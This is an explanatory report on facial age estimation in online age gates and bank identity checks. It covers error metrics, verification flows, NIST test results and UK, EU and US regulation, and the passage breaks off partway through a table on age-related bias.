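# Facial age estimation in identity checks and age gates: error rates, false fraud flags and appeals

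## What facial age estimation does and where businesses use it

Facial age estimation software estimates a person's age from a picture of their face, without identifying them. Websites and shops use it to decide whether someone is old enough for a restricted service. Banks and other regulated businesses can also use it to check whether a new customer's face fits the date of birth on their passport. The estimate is often a few years off and sometimes many, so whoever runs the system has to decide what happens to people whose age it gets wrong.

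A 22-year-old man might be refused access to an adult website because the software estimates from his selfie that he is 17. A 61-year-old woman might apply online for a bank account with a passport that gives her correct age, but the software estimates from her face that she is 48. The bank's system then flags the application as possible fraud, since a gap of 13 years could mean that the passport belongs to someone else. Both people told the truth. The man can resolve the error by proving his age another way, but the woman has already proved her age and now has to prove that she is the person in her passport.

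### How the software arrives at an age

POST, the UK Parliament's office for research on science and technology, breaks the process into three steps. The user takes or uploads a picture, the software converts it into a set of numbers that represents the face, and a model turns those numbers into an age or an age range. Developers train the model on faces of people whose ages they know, adjusting it until its answers come close to the true ones. *FATE*, a set of slides by Hanaoka (2025) on the tests that the US standards institute NIST runs on such software, gives 36.4 years as an example of the output. The decimal place does not mean that the estimate is accurate to a tenth of a year.

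Engineers of early systems chose which features to measure, such as wrinkle density or skin texture. Today's systems mostly use deep neural networks, which learn useful features from the training pictures. *Facial Age Estimation* (Guest, Lievens and colleagues, 2025) credits these networks with a large gain in accuracy but warns that their workings are opaque. The bank probably can't tell the woman what about her face led to an estimate of 48. The paper also points to a shortage of training pictures of children around the usual legal cut-offs, which is a problem because those are the ages most age gates have to distinguish.

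Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, NIST's report on its tests, sort the causes of error in age estimates into four groups: the photograph (lighting, focus, distortion), things a person can change from day to day (glasses, beard, make-up), slow changes such as sun damage, and lasting features such as skin tone or jaw shape. In NIST's test on a one-minute phone video of one person, the estimates varied from frame to frame even while the subject sat nearly still, and varied more when the subject talked, smiled or frowned. NIST also ran the software on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. All six algorithms discussed in the report overestimated his age, typically by around five years. The error often persisted across the whole series, and NIST does not know its cause.

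A second selfie may well correct the kind of error in the video, but it will do little to help someone like Kalina, who can expect much the same mistake at every site that uses similar software.

### How it differs from face recognition and age verification

Face recognition identifies the person in a picture. Developers train it on pairs of photographs with identity labels, and it compares a new picture with a stored one. Age estimation needs only one picture, which the operator can delete once the software has estimated the age, as Hanaoka and colleagues point out, although the operator may not do so. In the UK, facial data that identifies a person counts as "special category" data, which has stricter protection. Age estimation generally falls outside that category, according to POST, though ordinary data protection law still applies.

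An identity check may run both facial recognition and age estimation on the same selfie. Recognition compares the face with the passport photograph, and age estimation checks whether the person's estimated age is consistent with the date of birth in the passport.

POST uses "age verification" to mean confirming someone's age against a trusted source such as a passport. The face is not used to work out the age. NIST uses the term for software that analyzes a face to answer a yes-or-no question such as "over 25?", without consulting any record. Guest and colleagues use "verification" for checking a face against an age that the person has claimed. A buyer who reads that a product "verifies age" should find out which of these the seller means. Age assurance is the umbrella term for all the methods, whether or not they use a face.

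### Two jobs, and who pays for the mistakes

An age gate usually admits only people above a set age. The service has no reliable information about a visitor's age and uses the facial estimate in place of a document. The advantage is that most adults can get in without showing identification. Some gates exclude adults instead, and Hanaoka and colleagues give the example of a chat room for teenagers.

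If an age gate for adults lets a child in, the child bears the harm and the business may be fined. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a platform that fails to carry out the required checks risks a penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If the gate stops an adult, that adult bears most of the burden and must go through another check, hand over more personal information, or give up. NIST's report calls this "inconvenience", which is a fair description for someone with a passport, but an adult with no identity document may be shut out of something they are entitled to use. The business loses some custom when it stops adults, but it risks a fine for letting children in, so a sensible business will lean towards stopping too many adults.

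The second job arises in the know-your-customer (KYC) check, the identity check that a bank or other regulated business must make on a new customer. The business already holds a date of birth, and the estimate is only a hint about whether the document and the face belong to the same person. If the two ages differ by more than a set amount, the system raises an alert, called a mismatch flag. NIST's list of uses includes a similar job, checking that the photograph in a passport application is recent.

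A missed impostor costs the bank money and may do lasting damage to the real owner of the passport. A false fraud flag, meaning an alert on a customer whose stated age is true, takes up some of the bank's staff time. It is worse for the customer, who has to wait, comes under suspicion, and may lose the account without learning that the cause was how old she looks.

The same error can be harmless in one job and serious in the other. An age gate only has to put someone on the correct side of the limit, so the woman's thirteen-year error would make no difference there, because 48 and 61 are both over 18. In a cross-check, the size of the gap matters, in either direction and at any age. A bank would probably never have noticed the man's five-year error, because flagging every gap of that size would put a great many honest people under suspicion. A supplier's figures from one job are therefore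 a poor guide to how well its software will do in the other.

### The basic measures, worked through on five people

Suppose a rule sets a website's legal age at 18. Because the software makes mistakes, the site admits people based on their face alone only if their estimated age is at least 21. This higher age is the challenge age, and the three-year gap between it and the legal age is the buffer. Five people try to get in, including Luke, the 22-year-old from the start of this section.

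| Person | True age | Estimated age | Error in years | Result at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 16 | 19 | +3 | Stopped, correctly |
| Tom | 17 | 22 | +5 | Admitted: false accept |
| Priya | 19 | 20 | +1 | Stopped: false reject |
| Luke | 22 | 17 | −5 | Stopped: false reject |
| Helen | 40 | 37 | −3 | Admitted, correctly |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between estimated and true age, ignoring direction. In this example, it is (3 + 5 + 1 + 5 + 3) ÷ 5, or 3.4 years. The bias, which Guest and colleagues list as "mean error", is the average with the signs kept. Here it is (3 + 5 + 1 − 5 − 3) ÷ 5, or +0.2 years. A positive bias means that the software overestimates age on average, and a negative bias means that it underestimates it. The bias in this example is small only because the errors cancel out, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a bias of +0.2 years even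 though the software misjudged two of the five people by five years each.

A false accept is a person under the legal age who passes the age estimate, and a false reject is a person of legal age who fails it. Each rate is a share of its own age group. One of the two under-18s passed, a false accept rate of 50%, and two of the three adults failed, a false reject rate of 67%. Dividing by all five visitors would give lower figures that change with the mix of adults and under-18s, even with the same software.

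NIST calls these the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, follows the same convention in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), where a false positive is a child whom the check classifies as an adult. This can confuse fraud teams, who usually use "false positive" to mean an honest customer who has been flagged.

With no buffer, anyone estimated at 18 or over would get in, so Maya and Priya would both have passed. The buffer kept out one child, Maya, but also stopped one adult, Priya. Tom got in either way. Services differ over how large to make the buffer. POST describes a challenge age of 25 as common for a limit of 18, but 21 was the most common choice among the services Ofcom examined. Priya and Luke were falsely rejected, but they may still get in through a fallback check, such as showing a document, if the site offers one.

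### Where it is in use, and why its use grew

Instagram, Sony PlayStation and OnlyFans have deployed facial age estimation, and British supermarkets have tried it at self-checkouts for age-restricted purchases, according to POST. The best figures on scale come from Ofcom, which used its legal powers to demand information from 32 services (19 pornography services, nine social media services and four dating services). Facial age estimation was the most common method, used by 29 of them. Users of the 32 services completed over 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, against 3 million in the previous six months. The count includes document checks and other methods as well as facial age estimation, but excludes software that infers a user's age from behaviour on the service. Ofcom's sample is not representative of the whole market, though the choice of sample is unlikely to explain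 a 23-fold rise.

The main reason is the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms that host pornography, or content encouraging self-harm, suicide or eating disorders, to use "highly effective age assurance" to keep children away from it. Dedicated pornography sites have had to comply since January 2025, and wider duties took effect that July. Ofcom accepts facial age estimation as one of several methods that can meet this standard, but it does not accept users simply ticking a box to declare their age. The checks are also cheap. Ofcom had estimated a cost of 5 to 30 pence per check across the various methods, and the services' own average costs were generally towards the lower end of that range. Services cited compliance, accuracy, privacy and ease of use more often than cost as reasons for their choice.

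Australia set a minimum age of 16 for social media from 10 December 2025. In *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) report a ban for under-15s in Greece and plans for restrictions in France, Portugal, Austria and Denmark. Several US states, including Texas and Utah, have passed age-check laws. By September 2026, Meta, Google, TikTok and Roblox were all trying harder to identify which accounts belong to children, according to ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026).

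Britain's ban on social media for under-16s is due to start in March 2027 and will cover ten of the biggest platforms. To prepare for it, the regulator, Ofcom, published *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) in October. According to Stanciuc's *UK social media ban* (2026), facial age estimation is one of the four methods Ofcom backs, but Ofcom suggests that platforms pair it with a second method because it has a margin of error of a few years. Many adults will have to pass a check too. A limit of 16 also makes documents a slightly less dependable alternative, since Ofcom estimates that only about 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds have photo ID.

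In immigration, the UK Home Office plans to test facial age estimation in 2026 as a way to judge whether unaccompanied asylum seekers are children, despite objections from Human Rights Watch and others.

There is much less evidence about how banks use age estimation. Guest and colleagues list fraud prevention in insurance and financial services among the possible uses. ROC (2026), a US company that sells age estimation software, links demand for it to financial institutions tightening their identity checks on new customers, but ROC is describing its own market. Neither source indicates how many banks compare faces with birth dates or how often they flag someone like the 61-year-old. The sample behind Ofcom's 69 million checks included no banks.

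## Combining an age estimate with an identity document

Age gates and banks can use the same age estimation software at different stages of a check. An age gate usually starts with a selfie and asks for a document only if the age estimate is inconclusive. A bank needs the document anyway, so it starts there and uses a selfie to check it. A business can also estimate age from the photo on the document, or rely on a selfie alone.

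The order matters because a document can mislead in several ways, and a flow that catches one may miss another. The main ones are:

- an altered date of birth, where the holder has changed the date on their own document
- a borrowed document, which is genuine and unaltered but belongs to someone else
- a substituted photo, where an impostor has put their own picture on another person's document
- a data-entry error, where the customer mistypes the date or the scanner misreads it, and nobody is lying

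### Estimate first, document if needed

Several suppliers recommend this flow for age gates. It has four steps.

1. The visitor takes a selfie. The software checks that the picture is clear enough and that a live person is in front of the camera (a liveness check). Visitors without a working camera drop out here, as do those who don't want to photograph themselves for the site.
2. The software estimates the visitor's age. The output can be a single number, a range or an age group. ComplyCube's *Age Estimation Check* gives an example of 25 years, with a range of 20 to 28.
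3. The system compares the estimate with the challenge age. Anyone who reaches it gets in without showing a document.
4. Everyone else scans an identity document, and the software reads the date of birth and works out their exact age. Visitors who have no document, or won't hand one to this particular site, drop out here.

The business sets the rules. Persona, a supplier, lets it choose the thresholds and the second check, and vary its rules by region. Innovatrics' *Age Verification* bases the challenge age on the share of under-18s the business is willing to let through. At the strictest setting in its table, everyone estimated to be 43 or younger must show identification.

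Suppliers differ on what happens to someone whose estimated age is below the legal limit. In the shop checkout process that Regula, a Latvian identity verification company, describes, everyone estimated to be below the challenge age goes to a document scan or a human check. iDenfy's *Age Estimation That Converts* instead describes three zones: a pass above the challenge age, a document check inside the buffer, and a block for anyone "clearly below the limit". Because the block comes before the document step, Luke, the 22-year-old whom the software took for 17, might never get the chance to prove his age with his driving licence. But iDenfy also gives an example in which everyone estimated to be below a challenge age of 25 gets a document check. A buyer should find out which version is switched on, because an outright block avoids some document checks but can turn away adults who look very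 young.

In this flow, people who pass the facial age estimate never show a document. For everyone else, what the site detects depends on how thoroughly it checks the document. If it only reads the date of birth, Maya, who is 16, can get in with her older sister's driving licence. To stop her, the site has to compare her face with the photo on the licence, which Regula offers as an option. The site already has her selfie, so she doesn't have to do anything extra. But the comparison identifies her, so in the UK the stricter rules for special category data apply.

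Regula can also compare the date of birth everywhere it appears on a document: the printed text, the machine-readable lines at the bottom of a passport's photo page, a barcode or a chip. Someone who alters only the printed date would fail that comparison, whatever age they look. If the scanner misreads one of the dates, that would usually cause a mismatch too.

### Document first, then the selfie

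A bank that uses age estimation in its KYC check will probably work in this order:

1. The customer enters their details and scans a document. The software reads the name, date of birth and photo, and looks for signs of forgery. Customers with an expired document or an unreadable scan drop out here.
2. The customer takes a selfie, and face recognition compares it with the document photo. The output is a match or a failure. An honest customer with a very old photo may fail.
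3. The software estimates the customer's age from the same selfie and compares it with the age that the date of birth implies. The output is a gap in years.
4. If the gap is above a set limit, the system raises a mismatch flag. The bank can then ask for more evidence, pass the case to its staff or turn the customer away.

The customer does nothing new in steps 3 and 4, and may not know they exist. The 61-year-old woman would have seen only requests for her passport and a selfie, and then a delay.

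Incode, another supplier, sells the comparison as "age discrepancy" and says it targets tampered or forged documents, synthetic identities (invented people built from stolen data), and fraudsters whose faces don't fit the age on their ID. The comparison can catch some of each, but only when the two ages are far apart.

Suppose the bank's limit is ten years. If a 17-year-old alters his date of birth to make himself 18, the one-year gap is too small to distinguish from the software's ordinary errors. The comparison is therefore close to useless against the alteration that teenagers have most reason to make. The system would very likely flag a 30-year-old who uses a 61-year-old's passport, because the gap is about 31 years, but a careful thief would avoid this by choosing a victim of about his own age.

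The face match in step 2 is the main check against a borrowed document. The age estimate helps only if the match wrongly succeeds, as it might for a daughter who looks like her mother. The face match can't detect a substituted photo, because the selfie and the photo both show the impostor. If the forgery is good, the age estimate is one of the few checks left, which is probably the best argument for using it.

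Data-entry errors can also set it off. If the woman was born in 1965 but types 1956, the system will calculate her age as 70, and an estimate of 48 will look even more suspicious. The bank could find the mistake by comparing the date she typed with the one on her passport. This comparison is exact, needs no facial analysis, and can catch errors in the day or month that would never show up in an age estimate. It makes sense to do it first, so that a typing error doesn't look like fraud.

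### Estimating age from the document photo

Regula's software can also estimate an age from the photo on the document, without a selfie. The company announced the feature in February 2026 in *Rising Misuse of Authentic IDs Drives Shift to Biometric Cross-Checks* (2026), although a test version had appeared the previous September. In that version, the feature was off by default and needed Regula's separate face analysis software, according to the release notes, *Document Reader SDK 8.3* (2025).

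The software reads the date of birth and the date of issue, estimates the age of the person in the photo, and flags the document for review if the estimate doesn't fit the dates. It makes the same comparison for gender. The customer has nothing extra to do, so this flow loses people only after a flag.

Regula lists borrowed documents among the frauds the feature addresses, but the comparison can't catch them by itself, because the photo and date of birth in an unaltered passport belong to the same person, no matter who is holding it. Only a comparison with the live person would reveal the borrower. Biometric Update's *Regula builds age, gender estimation into ID document scans* describes what the feature can find more accurately, because it concentrates on real documents with altered details.

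The date of issue matters because the photo shows the holder as they looked when the document was new. The software should therefore compare the estimate with their age at that time:

gap = estimated age in the photo − (date of issue − date of birth)

Suppose the 61-year-old woman's passport is nine years old, so she was 52 when she got it, and the software estimates her age in the photo at 50. The estimate is two years below her age at issue but 11 years below her age today, so a bank with a ten-year limit would flag her if its system used today's age. The flag would result from the age of the passport, even though she told the truth and the estimate was close. Using today's age always makes the person in the photo seem too young, and the error grows every year until the document expires.

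Using the woman's current age can also hide a real fraud. A 63-year-old thief might steal her passport and put a recent picture of himself in it. If the software estimates the age in the picture at 63, that is only two years from her current age but 11 years from her age at issue. The correct comparison, with her age at issue, exposes him because the photo is too recent for the passport. Comparing a selfie with her date of birth would miss him because he chose a victim close to his own age.

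For some time, Regula's software has included calculated fields for the holder's age at issue and the number of years since issue, according to release notes for an earlier version. A business that builds its own comparison has to calculate these values itself. It should also allow a margin, because the photo can be older than the document if the issuing office reused it from a previous one. An age estimate from a selfie should be compared with the person's current age, since the selfie was taken that day.

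### Estimate alone

Some age gates use only a selfie, and ComplyCube's check can run this way. The check returns an estimated age, a range, a pass or fail against the threshold and a liveness score. ComplyCube notes that this does not verify an exact age or a date of birth. The company suggests adding a document check for borderline results, which would turn this into the first flow.

Without a document, there is no altered date or substituted photo to find, but a 15-year-old can still ask an older friend to take the selfie in their place. The liveness check would confirm that a real person is there, but not that this person will use the account.

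This flow collects the least information and is the hardest on anyone whose age the software gets wrong. If a second selfie doesn't help Luke, he has no other way to get in. A buffer makes this worse. At a challenge age of 25, a site with no second check would turn away most customers aged 18 to 24, however accurate its software is.

| Problem | Estimate first | Document, then selfie | Document photo | Estimate alone |
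|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered date of birth | Only at the document step, if the site checks for tampering | Tampering checks, or a large age gap | Only if the change is large | No document to check |
| Borrowed document | Only if the site adds a face match | Mostly the face match | No | No document to check |
| Substituted photo | Only if the site checks for tampering | Tampering checks, or a large age gap | If the face doesn't fit the age at issue | No document to check |
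| Data-entry error | Comparing the dates on the document | Comparing the typed and printed dates | Large errors in the year | No date to check |

### Why a bank still needs the date of birth

Banks in the United States and the European Union cannot accept an age estimate in place of an identity document, because the law requires them to collect an actual date of birth.

The US regulation *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR) normally requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number before opening an account. The bank must then verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who they are. It can use a document such as a passport, or other methods such as comparing the customer's details with a credit agency's records. The rule doesn't mention facial age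 estimation. A bank could use an estimate as supporting evidence, but not in place of the date of birth.

Under the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, businesses must collect a customer's "place and full date of birth", with somewhat looser rules for lower-risk cases. They must verify the customer's identity with an identity document or an approved form of electronic identification. The new requirements will apply to new customers from July 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

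AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, has drafted more detailed rules. Under the February 2026 version of its *Article 7 Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis* (2026), a business that checks customers remotely must use electronic identification first, and can scan a document only where that isn't available or the business can't reasonably expect it. The business must also make sure the customer is the person pictured on the document. Another part of the draft, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 6 Documents for the verification of identity*, requires the document to include a date of birth and a picture of the holder's face. The wording may change before the rules become final.

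International guidance is less strict about technology. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, published its *Guidance on Digital ID* in 2020 to help governments and businesses decide whether a digital ID is suitable for checking customers. A digital ID establishes who someone is, which an age estimate can't do.

None of these rules requires a bank to compare a customer's face with her date of birth, but the law affects what happens once a comparison has raised a flag. A US bank must keep a record for five years of how it resolved any "substantive discrepancy" it found while verifying a customer's details. The rule doesn't specify whether a 13-year gap in an age estimate would count. In the EU, a business that can't complete its checks must refuse the customer and consider reporting a suspicious transaction. AMLA's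 draft goes further and would require a business to stop a remote check if there are "any doubts" about the customer's identity. A bank that treats every mismatch flag as a doubt would have to stop checking the 61-year-old woman remotely, even though her passport is genuine and her face matches it.

Both sets of rules allow a gentler response while the bank investigates a flag. A US bank can set terms for how a customer uses an account while it is still verifying them. An EU bank can open the account but block transactions until the checks are complete.

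### Passport chips, mobile licences and the EU's age app

Some documents make a date of birth much harder to fake, so an age estimate adds less to the check. The chip in a modern passport holds the owner's name, date of birth and photo, with a digital signature from the government that issued it. Identigate's *EU AMLR 2027* (2026) explains that one test confirms the signature and another confirms that the chip is not a copy. If someone alters the printed date or replaces the printed photo, the passport page will no longer match the chip.

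The chip can't show that the person holding the passport is its owner. The bank still has to compare a live face with the photo on the chip, and an age estimate can serve as a weak backup if that comparison goes wrong. For the 61-year-old woman, a verified chip and a good face match would far outweigh a 13-year gap between her estimated age and her passport age. The gap could justify at most a second look at the match.

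Estimating age from the chip photo makes even less sense. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the photo or date of birth since the government issued the passport. Nearly every flag would therefore be a software error, and the exceptions would be the rare passports that the government issued on false information. A bank that reads chips could reasonably switch this check off.

A mobile driving licence, which a person keeps on their phone, works similarly. Malware or a tampered app may make the phone untrustworthy, so Regula has added a way for the business's server to check the licence's digital signature again, Biometric Update reports. The date of birth then comes from the issuing authority, so the customer doesn't have to type it.

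The European Commission's *Enrollment Options* describes how to use a passport to set up the EU's age verification app, which is for age gates. The user photographs the passport's machine-readable lines, holds the phone against the chip and records a short live video. The app compares the video with the photo from the chip locally on the phone, then deletes the passport data. If the faces match, the user receives a batch of digital proofs of age.

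A website that accepts one of these proofs learns only that the user meets the age limit, not their name or date of birth. According to the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, the cryptography also prevents websites from linking a person's visits to one another. Seven countries, including France, Italy and Ireland, are piloting the system in 2026. Biometric Update reports that each country can choose from age limits of 15, 16 and 18, and can release a separate app or build the function into a national digital wallet. In September 2026, the Commission proposed extending age checks across social media, app stores, games and AI services. *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) describes digital identity wallets as the long-term basis for these checks.

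When a visitor presents such a proof, a facial estimate adds almost nothing. Luke would get in, however young he looks. A child who knows a parent's PIN might be able to use the parent's phone. Requiring a selfie at every visit would catch some of these children, but it would also give up much of the privacy that the app is meant to provide. The estimate is more useful as an alternative for adults who don't have the app or don't want to install it.

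A bank needs a customer's full date of birth, so proof that she is over 18 isn't enough. Approved electronic identification can supply the date. If the customer identifies herself this way and never takes a selfie, there is no age estimate to compare with that date, and so no mismatch flag.

Where a business does use an age estimate, the four flows differ in what they collect and in who pays for the most likely mistakes:

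| Flow | Data collected | Main error | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate first, document if needed | A selfie from everyone, and a document from those below the challenge age | An older-looking child gets in without a document, or a young-looking adult can't complete the second check | The child who gets in; adults without a document |
| Document first, then selfie | A document, a date of birth and a selfie from everyone | A false fraud flag on someone who looks much older or younger than they are | The honest customer |
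| Document photo | An image of the document, including the photo and dates | A false fraud flag, especially if the system uses today's age; a borrowed document passes | The honest customer; the owner of the borrowed document |
| Estimate alone | A selfie | The system refuses an adult who has no other way in, or admits a child | Young-looking adults; the child who gets in |

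## Turning a mean absolute error into a rejection rate

A supplier might advertise a mean absolute error of 2.5 years, but a business buying the software needs to know how many visitors its age gate will stop. The Educated Guesswork blog post *Understanding age assurance accuracy* separates accuracy into how closely a test measures something and how well it sorts people on either side of a threshold.

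A short formula converts a mean absolute error into a rejection rate. It predicts fairly well how many adults will fail an age check. It is much less accurate for children, and in NIST's tests it made every algorithm look safer than it was.

### The normal-error formula

The formula assumes that the software has no bias and that its errors follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell-shaped curve in which small errors are common and large ones rare. The standard deviation, written σ, describes how wide the curve is. About two-thirds of errors are smaller than one σ. In a curve of this shape, the average size of an error is σ × √(2/π), or about 0.8σ, so a buyer who knows the MAE can work backwards:

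σ = MAE × √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 × MAE

An MAE of 2.5 years gives a σ of 3.13 years.

A visitor fails if the estimate falls below the challenge age. For someone of true age a and a challenge age of T, the chance of that is

chance of failing = Φ((T − a) / σ)

where Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point, measured in standard deviations. Excel calculates it with the function NORM.S.DIST.

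A 28-year-old at a gate with a challenge age of 25 fails only if the software underestimates her age by more than three years. Here T − a is −3, or −0.96 standard deviations, and Φ(−0.96) is 0.17, so about 17% of 28-year-olds will fail.

If the software overestimates everyone's age by b years, the formula becomes Φ((T − a − b) / σ), which has the same effect as lowering the challenge age by b years. The table gives the share of people who fail at a challenge age of 25, with σ at 3.13.

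| True age | No bias | Estimates one year too old | Estimates one year too young |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 99.5% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| 18 | 98.7% | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 94.5% | 89.9% | 97.2% |
| 22 | 83.1% | 73.8% | 89.9% |
| 25 | 50.0% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 28 | 16.9% | 10.1% | 26.2% |
| 30 | 5.5% | 2.8% | 10.1% |

The top row shows children whom the gate stops correctly. Everyone else in the table is an adult, so their failures are false rejects.

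Most of the false rejects between 18 and 24 come from the buffer, not the software's mistakes. The 17% of 22-year-olds who get in do so because the software overestimates their age. More accurate software therefore turns away more people of Luke's age at this gate. It helps them only if the business lowers the challenge age in response.

A bias of one year changes the error rates substantially but raises the MAE only from 2.5 to about 2.6 years, which a buyer could easily mistake for rounding. If the software estimates people a year too young, the share of 28-year-olds who fail rises from 17% to 26%. If it estimates them a year too old, the share of 17-year-olds who pass rises from 0.5% to 1.3%.

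To turn these rates into an overall rejection rate, the business has to know how old its visitors are. Educated Guesswork obtained false reject rates by age from the British supplier Yoti, for a challenge age of 20, and applied them to estimates of the ages of Facebook's and Pornhub's adult visitors. About 6.9% of Facebook's visitors would be rejected and 13.5% of Pornhub's, because Pornhub's are younger. These figures are rough, since the calculation assumes that visitors are spread evenly within each age bracket.

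### Checking the formula against NIST's measurements

Hanaoka and colleagues publish each algorithm's MAE and the share of people at each age whom it estimates to be 25 or over, which are the two numbers needed to check the worked example. The figures here come from the August 2025 edition and from "application" photos, which US immigration offices take with dedicated cameras and lighting. The algorithm cognitec-000, from the German company Cognitec, has an MAE of 2.5 years on these photos for people aged 18 to 24, the same as in the example.

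| True age | Formula: share who pass at 25 | NIST: share who pass at 25 | NIST's figure as a multiple of the formula's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 13 |
| 15 | 0.07% | 0.9% | 13 |
| 16 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 8 |
| 17 | 0.5% | 2.7% | 5 |
| 18 | 1.3% | 4.4% | 3.5 |
| 19 | 2.8% | 7.8% | 2.8 |
| 20 | 5.5% | 12.5% | 2.3 |

The formula predicts that about 5 in every 1,000 children aged 17 will get in, but NIST measured 27. Its predictions are too low at every age in the table, and they get worse for younger children, who need a larger error to be admitted.

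Part of the gap comes from how people count ages. Someone is 17 until their 18th birthday, so a typical 17-year-old is about seventeen and a half. Using that age raises the prediction to 0.8%, still less than a third of the measured rate. The same calculation underestimates the rate for 17-year-olds with all 33 algorithms in the tables, including Cognitec's, by a factor of about 2 to 17.

The comparison isn't an entirely fair test of the formula, because the MAE and the pass rates describe different people. The MAE comes from adults aged 18 to 24, in whatever mix of sexes and nationalities the archive contains. Each pass rate covers a single year of age and gives equal weight to twelve groups (men and women from six regions of birth).

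Another of NIST's tables avoids this problem by giving an MAE and a pass rate for the same children, aged 14 to 17. For girls, cognitec-000 has an MAE of 2.2 years, and 1.4% of them pass an age threshold of 25. The formula would have predicted only 0.6% even if every girl had been a day short of turning 18, so the mismatch between the tables can't be the whole explanation.

The formula is more accurate for adults. Averaged over every age from 18 to 71, it predicts that 13.9% will fail at a challenge age of 25, and NIST measured 13.9% for cognitec-000. The exact match is partly luck, but this rate is also easier to predict. Ages 18 to 24 make up about 13% of the range, and most people of those ages fail whatever the software's accuracy. People over 25 who fail roughly offset the few who pass. The MAE therefore has little effect on the overall failure rate, which was between 8% and 15% for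 30 of the 33 algorithms.

A business can therefore use the formula to plan how many fallback checks it will have to run, but shouldn't use it to estimate how many children will get in.

### The same MAE with different results

A buyer who no longer relies on the formula might still hope to compare products by MAE. Three of the algorithms Hanaoka and colleagues tested have an MAE of 3.5 years on application photos of people aged 18 to 24. For each, the formula predicts that 3.4% of 17-year-olds will pass an age threshold of 25.

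| Algorithm | MAE, ages 18 to 24 | Median absolute error | Standard deviation of absolute error | 17-year-olds who pass at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yoti-002 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 7.2% |
| roc-000 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 10.3% |
| cyberlink-000 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 14.9% |

Cyberlink's algorithm lets in twice as many 17-year-olds as Yoti's. The other two summary figures don't help distinguish the two algorithms, because they also don't show whether an estimate was too high or too low.

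These columns again mix different ages, but the result is much the same when the MAE and the pass rate come from the same children. For girls aged 14 to 17, cyberlink-001, cvut-001 and unissey-001 all have an MAE of 3.7 years, but their pass rates at a threshold of 25 are 2.3%, 10.0% and 12.7% respectively.

The MAE can even rank two products in the wrong order. On the same photos of girls, yoti-001 has a lower MAE than nominder-001 (3.4 years versus 3.9) but lets in more of the girls (9.0% versus 2.1%). In its report, NIST calls the MAE "not an appropriate metric" for deciding whether someone is over an age limit.

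### What the average leaves out

The MAE doesn't show whether a program's estimates are too high or too low, which determines whether an age gate's errors admit minors or stop adults. A program that adds exactly four years to everyone's age and one that subtracts four years both have an MAE of 4. At a challenge age of 21, the first would admit every 17-year-old, while the second would stop every adult under 25.

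Real software can come close to this. NIST measured an MAE of 4.55 years for roc-001 and 4.54 for neurotechnology-000 on about six million visa photos from Mexico. On average, roc-001 estimated people as 4.0 years too old, and neurotechnology-000 estimated them as 0.2 years too young. The photos include babies and small children, whose ages roc-001 overestimates badly, so its bias among adults is smaller.

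Large errors are also more common than they would be under a normal distribution. With an MAE of 2.5 years, the sizes of normally distributed errors would have a median of 2.1 years and a standard deviation of 1.9. For cognitec-000, the median is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 2.2, so the typical error is slightly smaller than expected, but the sizes vary more. Only large errors let a 17-year-old through an age gate with a seven-year buffer, because the software must overestimate their age by more than seven years.

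The standard deviation of 2.2 that NIST prints for cognitec-000 describes the absolute errors, with their signs removed. The σ in the formula is the standard deviation of the signed errors, which is about 3.1. A buyer who used 2.2 by mistake would conclude that only about one 17-year-old in 7,000 gets in, when the measured rate is one in 37.

*Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) reports the same excess of large errors in a test of software for Aadhaar, India's national identity programme. The software's MAE was 2.94 years on 283,515 photos. If the errors had been normally distributed, about 13 estimates would have been more than 15 years out, but 629 were. Some of those may be errors in the records rather than the software, because the researchers had only each person's declared date of birth.

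One reason for so many large errors is that some ages are much harder to estimate than others, and a single MAE averages them together. In the Indian test, the MAE was 0.75 years for the youngest children, 2.07 for people aged 15 to 20, and 3.76 for those aged 55 to 65. Small children change quickly and look much alike at a given age. By 60, decades of sun, illness and chance have made people of the same age look very different. The gap between age groups is much wider with some software. Hanaoka and colleagues report that, on application photos, youverse-000 has an MAE of 3.7 years for women aged 18 to 30 and 12.3 years for women aged 51 to 80.

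The overall MAE therefore depends on who was in the test. With the overall figure of 2.94, the formula gives a chance of about 2 in 10,000 that software would estimate an honest customer to be 13 or more years too young. With 3.76, the figure for the age group of the 61-year-old woman whose bank flagged her application, the chance is about 3 in 1,000, roughly 14 times higher. A bank that relied on the overall figure would think her far more suspicious than she is. Even the higher estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that errors are normally distributed and that the software is as likely to overestimate her age as to underestimate it.

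### Too old for the young, too young for the old

Software tends to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of older people. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean.

The software tends to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's because developers train it to keep its errors small. Suppose a hundred people in the training pictures look much alike but range in age from 17 to 23, with an average of 20. The software can't tell them apart, so it keeps its errors small by estimating 20 for all of them. That makes the 17-year-olds three years too old and the 23-year-olds three years too young. In the middle of the age range, such errors largely cancel, because a 40-year-old is about as likely to resemble people of 35 as people of 45. They can't cancel near the ends of the range. The Indian training pictures, for example, stop at age 75, so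 a 74-year-old can resemble many younger people in them but hardly any older ones.

Athar and colleagues measured the effect on their own photos and on six public collections, retraining the software for each. A positive figure means the software overestimated people's ages.

| Photos | Bias, all ages | Bias, under 20 | Bias, 60 and over |
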